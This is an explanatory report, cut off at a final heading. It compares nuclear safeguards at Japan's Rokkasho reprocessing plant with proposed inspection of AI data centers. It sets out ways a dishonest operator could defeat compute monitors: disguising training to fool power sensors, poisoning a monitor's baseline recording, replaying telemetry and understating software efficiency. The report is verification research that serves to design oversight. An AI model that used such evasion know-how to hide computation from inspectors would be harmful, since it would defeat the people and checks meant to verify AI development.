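Inspectors use six underwater cameras in the unloading bays to confirm that transport casks leave empty and that nobody has shielded the nearby radiation detectors. Another twelve cameras cover the storage ponds from the walls above. The detectors, eight for neutrons and eight for gamma rays, are in the canals that the fuel passes through. Spent fuel gives off both kinds of radiation, but other used reactor parts give off only gamma rays, so an operator who wanted to pass off a fuel assembly as scrap would have to hide its neutrons. The arrangement of the detectors also shows whether an item is going in or out.

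Combined cameras and detectors in the cell walls then follow each assembly to the shears. After the acid dissolves the fuel, neutron counters check the leftover metal hulls. The neutrons come from curium, which forms in reactor fuel along with plutonium. If inspectors know the ratio of curium to plutonium, they can estimate from the count how much plutonium is left in the hulls.

In the liquid section, inspectors rely mainly on level gauges. These push air out through thin tubes that reach different depths in a tank, and the pressure needed depends on the weight of the liquid above each tube's opening. The difference in pressure between two tubes gives the liquid's density. The density and pressure together give the level, which a calibration table converts into a volume.

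The operator monitors hundreds of vessels in this way, and the IAEA judged slightly fewer than 100 of them relevant to safeguards. The 12 most important have separate gauges for the inspectors. These gauges measured volume to within 0.05 percent during commissioning. For 80 others, the inspectors receive a copy of the signal from the operator's instruments, most of which are ordinary industrial gauges.

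Gauges cannot measure how much plutonium a liter contains, so inspectors also need samples. They load empty vials into a machine, which sends them through a network of pneumatic tubes at 20 meters a second to one of 23 sampling benches. Each bench can draw from up to 24 vessels. Sensors along the tubes record when a vial passes on its way to the bench and back to the laboratory, so a detour or an unexplained stop should show up in its travel time.

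Once the plutonium has become powder, 142 neutron detectors estimate how much is in the sealed boxes where machines process it. The operator packs the finished powder into canisters of three cans each. An instrument checks each canister's plutonium content, a scale weighs it to within about 0.04 percent, and a camera reads its number. More detectors and eight cameras track the canisters on their way to the store.

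The store has two independent surveillance systems. One consists of two cameras that overlook the storage pits. The other consists of neutron detectors at the entrance hatch, the unloading position and the personnel door, a seal on the back door, and a camera at the unloading point. If one system fails, the other can still show that nobody has disturbed the canisters, so inspectors do not have to remove and remeasure them.

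#### A shared weak point

There are fewer independent measures than instruments because some measures rely on the same sample. Inspectors check the hulls using the ratio of curium to plutonium in the sample from the input accountability tank. A bad input sample would distort both the main accounts and the hull check. Specialists still disagree about whether the undissolved fuel in the hulls has the same ratio as the solution.

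### Why process monitoring became the centerpiece

Because accounting was not sufficient at this scale, process monitoring became what Johnson and Ehinger call the "center piece" of the approach at Rokkasho. Inspectors would calculate how much plutonium was missing and also try to establish that the plant was running as declared.

A calculation shows the advantage. Suppose a tank holds 20,000 liters of dissolved fuel with 2 grams of plutonium per liter, or 40 kg in all. A volume error of 0.05 percent is 10 liters. To take 8 kg at once, somebody would have to remove 4,000 liters, which is 400 times the error. Taking only 10 liters from each batch would yield 20 grams at a time, so reaching 8 kg would require 400 batches, or about two years of production at Rokkasho's full capacity. A material balance lacks this advantage because the missing 8 kg has to be detected as a difference between very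 large totals.

A diverter who refilled the tank with another liquid would have to match the original's density, and the next sample might still reveal the missing plutonium. The advantage is smaller near the end of the process, where the solution is far more concentrated.

Software does most of the monitoring. It recognizes events such as filling, mixing and emptying, compares each one with a reference pattern for that tank, and checks that the volume leaving one tank matches the volume arriving in the next. This works only if the operator follows regular procedures, because a legitimate but unusual transfer also raises an alarm. At Tokai the software lagged behind the instruments, and inspectors had to rely on experience to interpret fairly crude graphs.

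Inspectors apply the same idea to neptunium, another element in spent fuel. The operator declares how much of it should go into each product and waste stream, and a different distribution would suggest that the plant is not running as declared.

#### A check every ten days

Inspectors planned small checks about every ten days because a single monthly check would have required sampling more tanks at once than the sampling system could. The system followed a preset program, and the solution would have moved before it had collected enough samples. Between checks, process monitoring gauges show where the solution went.

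### What proved excessive or weak

Rokkasho has about 70 surveillance cameras and more than 50 measuring or monitoring systems. Ehinger and Johnson think there are too many cameras. Inspectors spent a lot of time reviewing the images, even with better software, and a more inventive automatic system might have worked in many difficult places. In the product store, for example, a switch on the rail or hatch triggers the camera at the unloading point, so inspectors do not have to look through hours of images in which nothing moves.

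The sampling system was better than any before it, but inspectors had to schedule samples well in advance, a serious handicap for an approach that relied on random samples at short notice. Unattended monitoring was meant to keep fewer inspectors at the plant, and equipment that needed frequent repairs defeated that purpose. Ehinger and Johnson still regard well-trained inspectors on site as the most valuable resource. They attribute the heavy use of unattended equipment partly to Rokkasho's remote location and suggest that a plant within easy reach of Vienna could rely more on inspectors.

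Howsley and colleagues drew a different lesson in 1997, arguing that the IAEA had added new measures on top of the old ones and could now relax some traditional checks. They also thought it a mistake to quantify the assurance that comes from open access and continuous data, and preferred that inspectors gather evidence and judge it as a whole. In their view, a plant this open gave a "virtual guarantee" that inspectors would detect falsified data.

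Operators had an interest in fewer checks, though they were right that some measures overlapped. But without an estimate of what each measure adds, nobody can tell which ones the IAEA could safely drop.

### Candidates for AI data centers

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of inspection for AI data centers: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the network, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think each layer, fully developed, could verify compliance by itself, so several together would provide backup. This is a more ambitious goal than at Rokkasho, where no measure was sufficient alone. Their assessment is a forecast based on published research and 18 interviews with experts, and many of the technologies do not exist yet.

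#### Counting and sealing chips

Inspectors could start with an inventory. Scher and Thiergart think visits to count chips and install cameras could begin immediately if states allowed them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates video inspections of data centers as relatively established. These can be done by an auditor who tells staff over a video link where to point the camera, which is fairly intrusive every time, or by a permanent remote system, which is intrusive mainly during installation. Using these methods first for export controls could show how well they work before any international agreement depends on them.

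Chips could also report their location by answering signals from several servers, since the delay in each answer limits how far the chip can be from that server. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake the answers, so this method probably requires more secure chips than those now in use. Seals for servers are not ready either, and Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof enclosures among the things that still need development.

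An inventory shows that the chips are where they should be, but not how they are being used. Seals are less useful at a data center than at Rokkasho because a chip in a sealed rack can still be used to train a forbidden model, while plutonium in a sealed can stays as it was when inspectors measured it.

#### Recognizing training from power use

Researchers have tested power measurement more than any other inspection measure, mostly to find out whether it can distinguish training a model from running a finished one (inference). *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as temperature and power draw. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a sensor clamped around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. *Detecting AI Training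 in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter for a whole data center.

| Test | What it measured | Result without disguise | Result against the hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine built-in readings, once a second | 98% accuracy | 43% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current into one chip | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected; at least 98% with an extra rule |
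| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power of a data center | At least 96% of training detected in five minutes | At least 87% of runs detected in a day |

The built-in readings cost nothing to collect, but they pass through software that the operator controls, so the operator could replay old readings while the chip does something else. An external sensor avoids this problem.

Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Training was easiest to recognize at the end of each step, when the chip updates the model and its power briefly dips. The hardest disguise to detect mixed ordinary inference with occasional updates to a small add-on to the model. The extra rule checks for the power dip. The four disguises they tried slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, so even a successful disguise would delay training.

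Individual dips can't be made out in the power use of a whole data center, but large training runs have a rhythm. Roughly once a second, the chips calculate together and then exchange results, and the site's power rises and falls with them. Kimpson and colleagues found that a meter taking two readings a second could follow this rhythm even as the rhythm drifted. An operator could blur the rhythm by varying the amount of work in each step. The most extreme version of this hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute periods, but in small experiments it took 93 to 267 percent more computing to train a model equally well. The power data came from a simulated data center. Any other work with a similar rhythm would also be flagged as training.

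#### Comparing power with a recording

Kimpson tested a method that needs no examples of forbidden work. Inspectors record a chip's current during permitted work and later look for anything that differs from the recording. On one H200, the method detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

A rate estimated from one alarm is uncertain. But if each of 100,000 chips had such a monitor and the rate held, inspectors would face more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, far more than they could investigate. They would have to combine signals from many chips or set a stricter threshold, and the test does not show how much sensitivity they would lose by doing so.

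A dishonest operator could also tamper with the recording used to set the monitor's alarm threshold. When Kimpson added 18 short stretches of training to the 340 stretches of permitted work in that recording, the monitor completely missed one form of disguised training and raised no false alarms that might have warned inspectors. Testing the monitor with undisguised training would not have exposed the problem, because the monitor still caught that. The IAEA faces a similar risk during commissioning, when a dishonest operator can make a reprocessing plant's normal errors look larger than they are.

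#### Estimating the amount of work

Recognizing training does not help much at a site that is allowed to train models. Inspectors there need to know how much work the chips did, and power use is a poor guide to this.

The energy a chip needs for one operation depends on the numbers it multiplies and the format in which it stores them. An operator can run its declared work with as little energy as possible, let inspectors assume that it took more, and use the difference for hidden work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured the energy per operation on an Nvidia A100, an older chip, in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026). Declared work in a 16-bit format used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation, and hidden work in an 8-bit format used as little as 0.51.

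In the worst case, declared work takes up 42 percent of the chip's capacity. The energy that inspectors cannot rule out is then enough for hidden work of

0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 + 0.26 ≈ 1.16

times the chip's full capacity in the declared format. The 0.26 reflects uncertainty about the power the chip uses when idle. The hidden work would also fit into the remaining time, because the chip runs twice as fast in the 8-bit format: (1 − 0.42) × 2 = 1.16. A power meter alone therefore cannot exclude more hidden work than the chip could have done if it had spent all its time on declared work.

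This is an upper limit, and it may not be possible to reach all the extremes at once. A schedule the researchers constructed still hid at least 0.41 of capacity. With the tightest restrictions they considered, which included rerunning the declared work under the same conditions, the limit fell to 0.059. The illustrative site with 100,000 chips could perform about 3.2 × 10²⁷ operations a year at full speed. If that figure of 0.059 held there, the operator could still hide about 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, or 19 times the EU threshold.

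#### Watching the network

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a device on every data cable between a site and the outside world. The device computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of all the traffic. Inspectors keep only the hashes, but they can later ask the operator to submit the original data to a secure facility, which checks the data against the hashes. If the operator has misreported 0.1 percent of the records, 3,200 random requests have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record.

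Nobody has built the device, though its designers think a small team could produce a demonstration version in a few months. It is meant to stop the results of hidden work from leaving the site unnoticed, but it would not stop the work. It would also need guards or cameras alongside it, since somebody could carry a finished model out on a drive. Devices on the cables between chips would reveal more about the work, but Baker and colleagues expect the strongest versions to need redesigned hardware.

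Scher and Thiergart suggest the simpler measure of limiting the network's speed. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast internal connections but only a slow one to the rest of the site. The slow connection could carry a model's answers to users but not the much larger amounts of data that chips exchange during a big training run. This needs only small changes to existing technology and no access to the operator's code. It suits a site whose operator has agreed only to run models, but it would severely hamper one where training is allowed.

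#### Logs and reruns

Power and network data are most useful if inspectors can compare them with a record of declared work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes secure processors, attached to AI chips, that would issue "receipts" showing what data a chip handled and what it did with them. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips. One unsolved problem is that an operator might bring in the results of other computing disguised as training data.

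Some chips already have security features that could support such logs. Baker and colleagues think these could eventually give inspectors the clearest view of a chip's work, but inspectors would have to trust the chip's supplier, and some existing chips may be too insecure to keep.

Inspectors can check whether a log is true by rerunning samples of the work, but differences in rounding make it difficult to repeat the work exactly. *OVIG* (2026) therefore compares the corrections that each training step makes to the model and accepts small differences caused by hardware. The tolerance has to be wide enough for honest operators to pass, and a dishonest operator might find ways to exploit it.

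Reruns would take place on a computing cluster that both sides trust, much as the on-site laboratory at Rokkasho analyzes samples for two inspectorates. If the cluster stood next to the data center, the operator would not have to send its models abroad, and inspectors would get results sooner. No such cluster exists, and Scher and Thiergart call it "a tall order".

#### People and undeclared sites

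None of these devices can find a data center that inspectors do not know about. LASCAR dealt with declared plants and could leave this problem to others, but an agreement on AI would have to address it. Scher and Thiergart suggest tracing chips from the factories, since few companies make them and a hidden building may be hard to spot. This would work better for future chips than for those already sold. Satellite images can help find large sites, and *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) discusses monitoring the electricity grid for signs of undeclared computing.

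Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs and interviews the measures closest to ready, because they have precedents and need no new technology. Both can reveal hidden sites as well as false declarations at known ones. Their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Automation could weaken them, since a site that needs fewer staff has fewer potential witnesses. Intelligence agencies can act without the other state's consent, but they may be unable to show their evidence to anyone else, so their accusations might not convince other governments.

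### How the measures might fit together

Scher and Thiergart conclude that most of the technical measures need years of research, but that greater access for inspectors can often replace them. An early system would therefore have people on site counting equipment and reading the operator's records, and would resemble inspection at Karlsruhe more than the automated system at Rokkasho.

Suppose the site with 100,000 chips is allowed to train models with up to 10²⁵ operations, and the operator secretly trains a larger one. The chip inventory would still be correct. A power meter would show training, as expected. The finished model might never pass through the network device if somebody carried it out of the building. If the operator covered up the run by inventing experiments, reruns would be most likely to expose it. If the operator did the run while declaring the chips idle, a power meter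 should show that they were busy. But if it hid the run by understating how efficiently its software works, the reruns would match the log, and inspectors would need either a witness or a better estimate of how long the declared work should have taken.

Inspectors would therefore depend heavily on the log, as they do on the input sample at Rokkasho. They would use it to choose which work to rerun, to interpret the power readings and to work out how much computing was unexplained. They would want at least one source of evidence that did not rely on the log, such as interviews or their own count of idle racks.

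Rokkasho's sampling problem could also recur at AI data centers. To rerun a piece of training, inspectors need a saved copy of the model from the moment that piece began. If the site could save copies from only a few racks at a time, or needed a day's notice, an operator could move hidden work to racks that were not due for a check. Inspectors should be able to request records from any set of racks for the same randomly chosen moment, and the operator would need enough storage to keep them.

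## Sharing instruments while reaching independent conclusions

Inspectors at Rokkasho rely on hundreds of signals, and the IAEA could not install a separate instrument for each. LASCAR's experts therefore recommended joint-use instruments, which supply data to at least two of the IAEA, the state and the operator. Ehinger and Johnson explain that money was short, the plant had little spare room, and the equipment was hard to access.

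Two passages describe the forum's preference slightly differently. In one, the forum would have liked inspectors to have independent instruments but accepted that they might sometimes have to use the operator's. In the other, it recommended sharing instruments, preferably the operator's own systems. Either way, the forum's condition was that the IAEA properly authenticate the data.

Tolk and Zendel (2009), in *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment*, a presentation from Sandia National Laboratories and the IAEA, add that sharing can reduce inspectors' and technicians' exposure to radiation. The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement also requires it to make full use of the state's accounting system and avoid unnecessary duplication.

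Sharing instruments became normal at Rokkasho. Ehinger and Johnson's list of inspection systems includes 18 that measure, watch or take samples. The IAEA shares 12 of them with the Japanese inspectorate and another five with both the inspectorate and the operator. It keeps only one for itself, a set of standard portable equipment for checking bottles of uranium.

### Three assurances

*Authentication of Nuclear Material Assays Made with In-Plant Instruments*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory paper that predates the forum, developed a general approach to authentication while the IAEA was still evaluating whether to use instruments under an operator's control. At Rokkasho, the agency needed three assurances about any instrument it shared.

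The data had to be genuine, meaning that they came from a known source and that nobody had altered, removed or substituted them.

The data also could not help the operator shape its declaration. Suppose a canister holds 10 kg of plutonium and the inspectors' instrument reads 9.8 kg because of an ordinary measurement error. An operator who saw the reading first could remove 0.2 kg, declare 9.8 kg and match the inspectors' figure exactly. Forty such canisters would yield 8 kg. If the operator has to declare first, it does not know whether the instrument will read high or low, so a false figure may stand out.

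Finally, the state had to be unable to use what it knew about the instruments to help the operator defeat inspection. This requirement is awkward because the usual partner of the IAEA, whose job is to detect diversion by the state, is the state's own inspectorate. A partner who sees the data knows when a camera has failed. If a motion detector triggers the camera, a partner who sees the trigger signals can work out how much movement sets it off.

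Tolk and Zendel write that when the IAEA tests equipment, it assumes an adversary who knows everything about the system except the passwords and secret keys. This adversary can probably obtain a copy to practice on, can make perfect counterfeits of any enclosure it damages, and can reach every cable outside a sealed enclosure. Partners often find the resulting restrictions frustrating and ask why the IAEA does not trust them. Tolk and Zendel answer that such trust would let the partner alter the data, and that only the agency's director general could authorize it. They add that people often ask whether anyone has ever tried to tamper with the IAEA's equipment, and that "I don't know" is the only valid answer without adequate authentication.

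### From the tank to the inspectors' computer

The level gauges in Rokkasho's tanks show how authentication works. At the 80 tanks where inspectors rely on the operator's sensors, a splitter sends one copy of the signal to the operator's control system and another to the inspectors' cabinet. Anyone who can alter the signal before it reaches the splitter can deceive the inspectors, so protection has to begin as close to the sensor as possible.

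The physical part of that protection is enclosures and cable conduits that show any attempt to open them. Inspectors add seals and sometimes cameras or motion sensors. Inside the enclosure, a computer gives each reading a digital signature, a code calculated from the data and a secret key. If somebody later changes the reading, the code no longer matches it. A time stamp prevents the operator from passing off last week's readings as today's.

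A signature cannot show that the sensor measured the right thing. Without touching the electronics, someone could change the pressure in the tube or put shielding in front of a radiation detector. Inspectors therefore also use portable pressure gauges, cable testers and sealed reference sources whose correct reading they already know.

Inspectors can also compare neighboring vessels, because the volume leaving one tank should match the volume arriving in the next. To hide a diversion, the operator would have to falsify both readings consistently, and probably those of later tanks as well. IAEA guidance from 2019 on the design of reprocessing plants notes that inspectors may not need to authenticate every sensor if they can compare its data with data from independent or authenticated sensors. The separate gauges on Rokkasho's 12 most important vessels can provide data for this comparison.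 But these gauges use the same tubes inside the tanks as the operator's gauges, so inspectors also monitor the airflow through the tubes on the two most critical tanks.

Short-notice visits and samples make it harder to prepare a deception. The IAEA also normally withholds its measurements from the operator and the state until the operator has declared its own figures, which keeps the declaration independent of them. The operator's accounting system therefore has to be fast to avoid delaying everyone.

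Delayed release does not work for every shared instrument. According to the IAEA's guidance, the operator uses the neutron detectors on Rokkasho's powder-processing boxes to help declare how much plutonium is there, and inspectors use the same detectors to verify the declaration. Authentication can show that nobody changed the readings, but if the detectors are wrong, the declaration and the check may both be wrong. This makes the calibration with known amounts of plutonium during commissioning especially important, along with the other records the operator uses for its declaration.

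Sharing also restricts the partner. Tolk and Zendel explain that the partner cannot open a sealed instrument without the IAEA present, even after a breakdown, and that the IAEA must approve and install every software update. Some data may never reach the partner. The head of the safeguards department must approve each arrangement, which also requires a study of how someone might defeat the equipment in that use.

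### Why the advice changed

Most of the shared systems at Rokkasho were originally designed with little or no authentication, and adding it later raised their cost significantly. Johnson and Ehinger think that early coordination with the developers and proper vulnerability testing could have avoided much of this work. The forum had stated the condition years before, but the parties had not written it into the equipment specifications.

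The IAEA had planned to share the operator's system for measuring plutonium in waste drums, but dropped the plan because it could not justify the cost of authenticating the system. Inspectors instead bring their own gamma-ray detector on a trolley and measure a random selection of drums for about 15 minutes each. The expected detection limit is less than 1 gram of plutonium. They still receive the operator's results, but treat them as a declaration to check. This approach is sensible for drums because inspectors can measure them again, but it would not work for liquid that has already moved to another tank.

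In 2009 Ehinger and Johnson strongly recommended that the operator, the state and the IAEA each have independent instruments wherever possible. They thought equipment owned and controlled by the IAEA might have been more practical and even cheaper, since it would have needed less authentication. A year later they wrote more cautiously that solely owned systems "may be a better choice when possible".

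This was a partial reversal, because on one of Ehinger and Johnson's two accounts the forum had also preferred independent instruments in principle and recommended sharing only to save money and space. At Rokkasho, authentication used up some or perhaps all of the expected savings, but Ehinger and Johnson do not give separate costs for the two options. They also accept that lack of space will always force the parties to share some systems. In its 2019 guidance, the IAEA expects most plants to have a mixture of shared and independent systems. It advises designers to include authentication before anyone buys a joint-use system, because leaving it until later can make the equipment unusable for inspection.

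### Sharing at J-MOX

Rokkasho's operator is building J-MOX, a neighboring plant that will turn Rokkasho's plutonium-uranium powder into reactor fuel. The inspection plans for J-MOX still include extensive joint use of equipment. *J-MOX Project* (Chew, Emmer and colleagues, 2024) describes more than 20 unattended measuring systems and more than 50 cameras. The IAEA, the Japanese inspectorate and the operator will each own and maintain some of the equipment.

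Staff of these three organizations argue that nobody could safeguard such a large and complex plant without sharing resources. J-MOX will be fully automated, so most instruments have to run unattended and fit in with the machines around them. Standard components and software are also supposed to make the systems cheaper to install and maintain. The timing may have mattered too. The IAEA first drafted its approach in 2006, three years before Ehinger and Johnson published their advice. But the agency was revising that approach in 2024, and joint use remained one of its main principles.

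The main change from Rokkasho is that, since 2006, a joint technical committee has reviewed the requirements, designs, test plans and test results for each shared system before work moves to the next stage. This lets the IAEA object to a missing authentication feature while it is still fairly cheap to add.

In 2024 the IAEA still had to work out how to split and authenticate the signals from the operator's system for measuring plutonium in glove boxes. Los Alamos was developing the system for the operator, and the IAEA had asked the laboratory to help find a cheaper way to share it while leaving the IAEA in control of authentication. The laboratory's knowledge would be useful, but a different group should test the result, because Los Alamos would otherwise be looking for weaknesses in its own design.

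J-MOX cannot yet show whether this approach works. Construction stopped after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and work on the main building resumed only in September 2022. When Chew and colleagues wrote, the operator could not install the inspection equipment until Japan's nuclear regulator completed its safety reviews.

### Whose instruments to trust at a data center

Inspectors of AI data centers could use readings that the operator already collects, security functions inside the chips, or separate devices. The table shows what each side would have most reason to fear.

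| Source of data | Who controls the design | Main risk for inspectors | Main risk for the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's readings | Operator and its suppliers | False or replayed readings | Exposure of customers' activity |
| Functions inside the chip | Chip maker | Secret access for the maker or its government, and flaws nobody can repair | Remote interference with the chips |
| Separate devices | Inspectors, or all parties together | Tampering at the site and imprecise readings | Hidden functions for spying or sabotage |

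The operator's readings are the cheapest to obtain, but they pass through software the operator controls. Inspectors could treat these readings as a detailed declaration that they check by other means, much as they treat the waste-drum results at Rokkasho. Tolk and Zendel say the IAEA may also use data from untrusted equipment to test whether other evidence is consistent.

#### Functions inside the chip

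A chip's security features can further support its readings. "Secure boot" restricts the chip to approved system software, which could then sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a particular AI model. Confidential Computing is meant to let two parties run an agreed program on their secret data without seeing each other's. According to Baker and colleagues, Britain's AI Security Institute has used versions of it to test a model confidentially in a pilot with the AI developer Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined.

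But inspectors would have to trust the chip's maker. An American inspector might accept a certificate from an Nvidia chip, while a Chinese inspector would have to consider whether Nvidia or the US government could forge it. The positions would be reversed for Huawei's chips. Amazon both designed and owns the chips at its New Carlisle site, so a certificate from one of those chips would be close to a statement by the operator.

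Even an honest maker may have made mistakes. Baker and colleagues report that a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020. In 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's security technologies. Engineers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100 chips at $30,000 each, for example, would cost $120 billion. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state.

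#### Separate devices

Separate devices avoid some of these problems because their designers can put security ahead of speed. Inspectors can also fit some of them to chips already in use. But the devices observe the chips from outside, which leaves a larger margin of error. Baker and colleagues think that accurate monitoring might require a sensor on every chip. With one sensor for each 72-chip rack, the illustrative site with 100,000 chips would need only about 1,400 sensors, but the error would be larger.

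Inspectors could follow Rokkasho's example and combine these sources. They could put their own devices at a few important points, such as the main power feeds, and on some randomly chosen racks, then compare the results with the operator's readings elsewhere. The operator's readings would have to add up to what the inspectors' meters showed. Chip certificates could provide further evidence without the whole system depending on them. An operator could still report power use accurately but misdescribe the work, so inspectors would also need to rerun some of it.

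### Devices that rivals could each check

At Rokkasho, an instrument has to satisfy the IAEA, Japan and sometimes the operator, and nobody seriously expects the IAEA to use it for theft. But an AI developer would have reason to fear theft if inspectors from a rival country brought an instrument into its data center.

Baker and colleagues propose that all parties use devices with the same simple, published design, which each party could study and perhaps help develop. The inspected party would observe manufacturing, scan the finished devices and take apart a random sample. Inspectors could get the devices from suppliers they trust, put them in enclosures that reveal tampering, and return to examine a random sample of the enclosures.

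Taking devices apart works better against widespread cheating than against a single altered device. Suppose the parties order 1,700 devices for the site with 100,000 chips and dismantle 300 at random, leaving 1,400 to install. If someone has altered 17 of the 1,700, the parties have about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one, but the chance falls to 18 percent if only one is altered. The parties would therefore also have to limit the harm one altered device could do.

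*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considered installing such devices only at the data centers that train the most powerful models. Even without a treaty, companies or states could use them to support claims about how they had trained a model, which might reduce the pressure on competitors to abandon safety rules. But the devices would reveal nothing about data centers that lacked them, so states could secretly continue an AI race there.

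The 2026 proposal for fingerprinting a data center's outside traffic is meant to avoid needing a processor that both sides trust. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites Brundage and colleagues' four-level scale for AI audits, whose highest level includes short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample hardware and continuous monitoring for deception. Brundage and colleagues consider this level not yet technically or organizationally feasible. Ordinary inspection visits, by contrast, need no new technology.

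The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require operators to switch off chips whenever inspectors could not adequately verify their use, and inspectors or approved devices would check that the chips stayed off. This rule would give chip owners a strong reason to build authentication in early. An inspector's doubts about an instrument could also lead to an extremely expensive shutdown for the operator, so the parties would need to agree in advance on what counts as adequate verification.

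### Protecting models and customers' data

Nuclear inspectors withhold their data mainly so that the operator cannot adjust its declaration to match. At an AI data center, the operator would also want to control what information inspectors take away. A device that reads network traffic might capture model weights, training data or customers' questions. A power sensor reveals much less, which is a good reason to use one wherever it is sufficient.

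Limiting how much data a device can send provides some protection even if its software is malicious. A device restricted to 1,000 bits a second would need about 250 years to send one terabyte of model weights, but 1,400 such devices together could do it in about two months. The operator would therefore need to limit the total data leaving the site as well as the amount each device sends. It could also check whether the messages contain only the agreed information.

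The operator would also need protection during more detailed checks, such as rerunning part of a training run. Baker and colleagues suggest a trusted computing cluster with two layers of security. Inspectors would supply and guard the computers inside, while the operator controlled the surrounding room, blocked radio signals and searched people for storage devices as they left. A test could return only "pass" or "fail" instead of showing the model's answers. If a dispute required the original data, both sides could seal it and keep it on site, as Johnson and Ehinger recommend for sensitive plant documents.

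Customer data complicates inspection because it may belong to neither the operator nor the AI developer. A cloud company could agree to inspection and still be unable to show inspectors a hospital's records. The parties could exclude the contents of customers' requests from routine checks and record only how much computing each request used. They would then have to make sure that nobody could disguise training as customer traffic.

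Inspectors would still need some form of delayed release, because an operator that knew what the inspectors' power meters had recorded could write a log to match. The operator has meters of its own, though, so keeping the inspectors' readings secret would help less than it does with plutonium. Inspectors would gain more by making the operator commit to its log before it knows which hours or racks they will examine. For example, the operator could give them a digital fingerprint of the log every hour and reveal the contents only when they ask. It could not later change an entry without changing the fingerprint.

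### Keeping the site running

The IAEA's 2019 guidance advises designers to minimize physical connections between the inspectors' data systems and the operator's, partly to prevent interference with the plant. A sensor clamped around a power cable easily meets this standard, but a device that network traffic must pass through does not, because its failure could stop thousands of chips. A device that only receives a copy of the traffic would be safer, provided the splitter that makes the copy is reliable.

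The danger is greater if a device can enforce the rules as well as report on them. Some proposals would make chips slow down or stop unless they receive regular permission to run. Scher and Thiergart mention an enclosure that destroys the chip inside if it detects tampering. These measures might also prevent the use of stolen or hidden chips, but a software fault, or a rival government with the right key, could shut down a data center. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. An early system would be safer if its devices could only observe and people made any decision to switch chips off.

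Sealed devices would also have to fit the pace of maintenance. After their experience at Rokkasho, Ehinger and Johnson recommended modular instruments with spare parts kept on site, so that inspectors could make repairs quickly. But a data center may replace servers every day, far from the nearest inspector. If every repair had to wait for an inspector, the operator would have a commercial reason to ask for fewer seals. The operator could instead do this work under the inspectors' cameras and keep the old parts for them to examine.

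## Fitting inspection into design and construction

A reprocessing plant's tanks and pipes stand in shielded rooms called cells, which become far too radioactive to enter once dissolved fuel has passed through them. A technician can't go in to replace a faulty sensor, as one could in a data center, so inspectors depend on what the builders installed beforehand. LASCAR's experts therefore wanted operators to hand over their designs early. The operator at Rokkasho did so, but the inspectors still had to deal with a tank that gave false readings and a data system that came too late.

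### Rokkasho's schedule

The IAEA set up its project office for Rokkasho two years before construction started. The plant was originally due to be completed in 1997 (Suzuki 2023, *Rokkasho redux*) but was still unfinished in the fall of 2026.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1987 | The IAEA begins planning inspection |
| 1988–1992 | LASCAR meets |
| 1991 | The IAEA sets up its project office |
| 1993 | Construction starts |
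| 1997 | Original completion target |
| 2006–2008 | The operator tests the plant with spent fuel |
| 2013 | New Japanese safety rules take effect |
| 2020 | The operator obtains a permit under the new rules |
| 2021 | The regulator begins reviewing the detailed design |
| August 2024 | The operator postpones completion to the fiscal year ending in March 2027 |
| June 2026 | The operator finishes its first full explanation of the design to the regulator |

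The tests of 2006 to 2008 revealed technical problems, and the safety review has taken most of the time since 2013. The postponement in 2024 was the 27th since construction began, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant delayed until at least 2027* (2024). One major reason for the postponement was the slow review of how the ground under the plant would behave in an earthquake.

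A 28th delay looks likely. Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026) quoted the governor of Aomori, the prefecture that includes Rokkasho, as saying that completion "will definitely be delayed" again, while the national government insisted that the deadline stood. In June the operator finished explaining its design, more than six months late, and said it needed another three or four months to prepare an amended application (Saitama Shimbun, *Japan Nuclear Fuel Finishes Explanations in Reprocessing Review*, 2026). Four days later, Kansai Electric's *Report to Fukui Prefecture on Progress on the Spent Fuel Roadmap* (2026) still described the target as unchanged, because the operator planned to do several remaining jobs in parallel. But in July a senior energy official told the governor that completion might slip (Saitama Shimbun, *Aomori Governor Asks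 for a More Realistic Schedule*, 2026). The operator was still preparing its application when the regulator's review panel met on September 7 (Nuclear Regulation Authority, *Results of Deliberations on Japan Nuclear Fuel's Design and Construction Application*, 2026).

According to the operator's definitions, cited in a questionnaire by the campaign group FoE Japan (2026), "completion" is when the regulator confirms that the plant has passed its inspections, and "operation" begins later, when the plant first shears new spent fuel. In January the operator planned to reprocess 70 tonnes of fuel between October 2027 and March 2028 and to reach 400 tonnes a year, half of the plant's capacity, in the fiscal year that starts in April 2030 (International Panel on Fissile Materials, *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho*, 2026).

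### What nobody has tested

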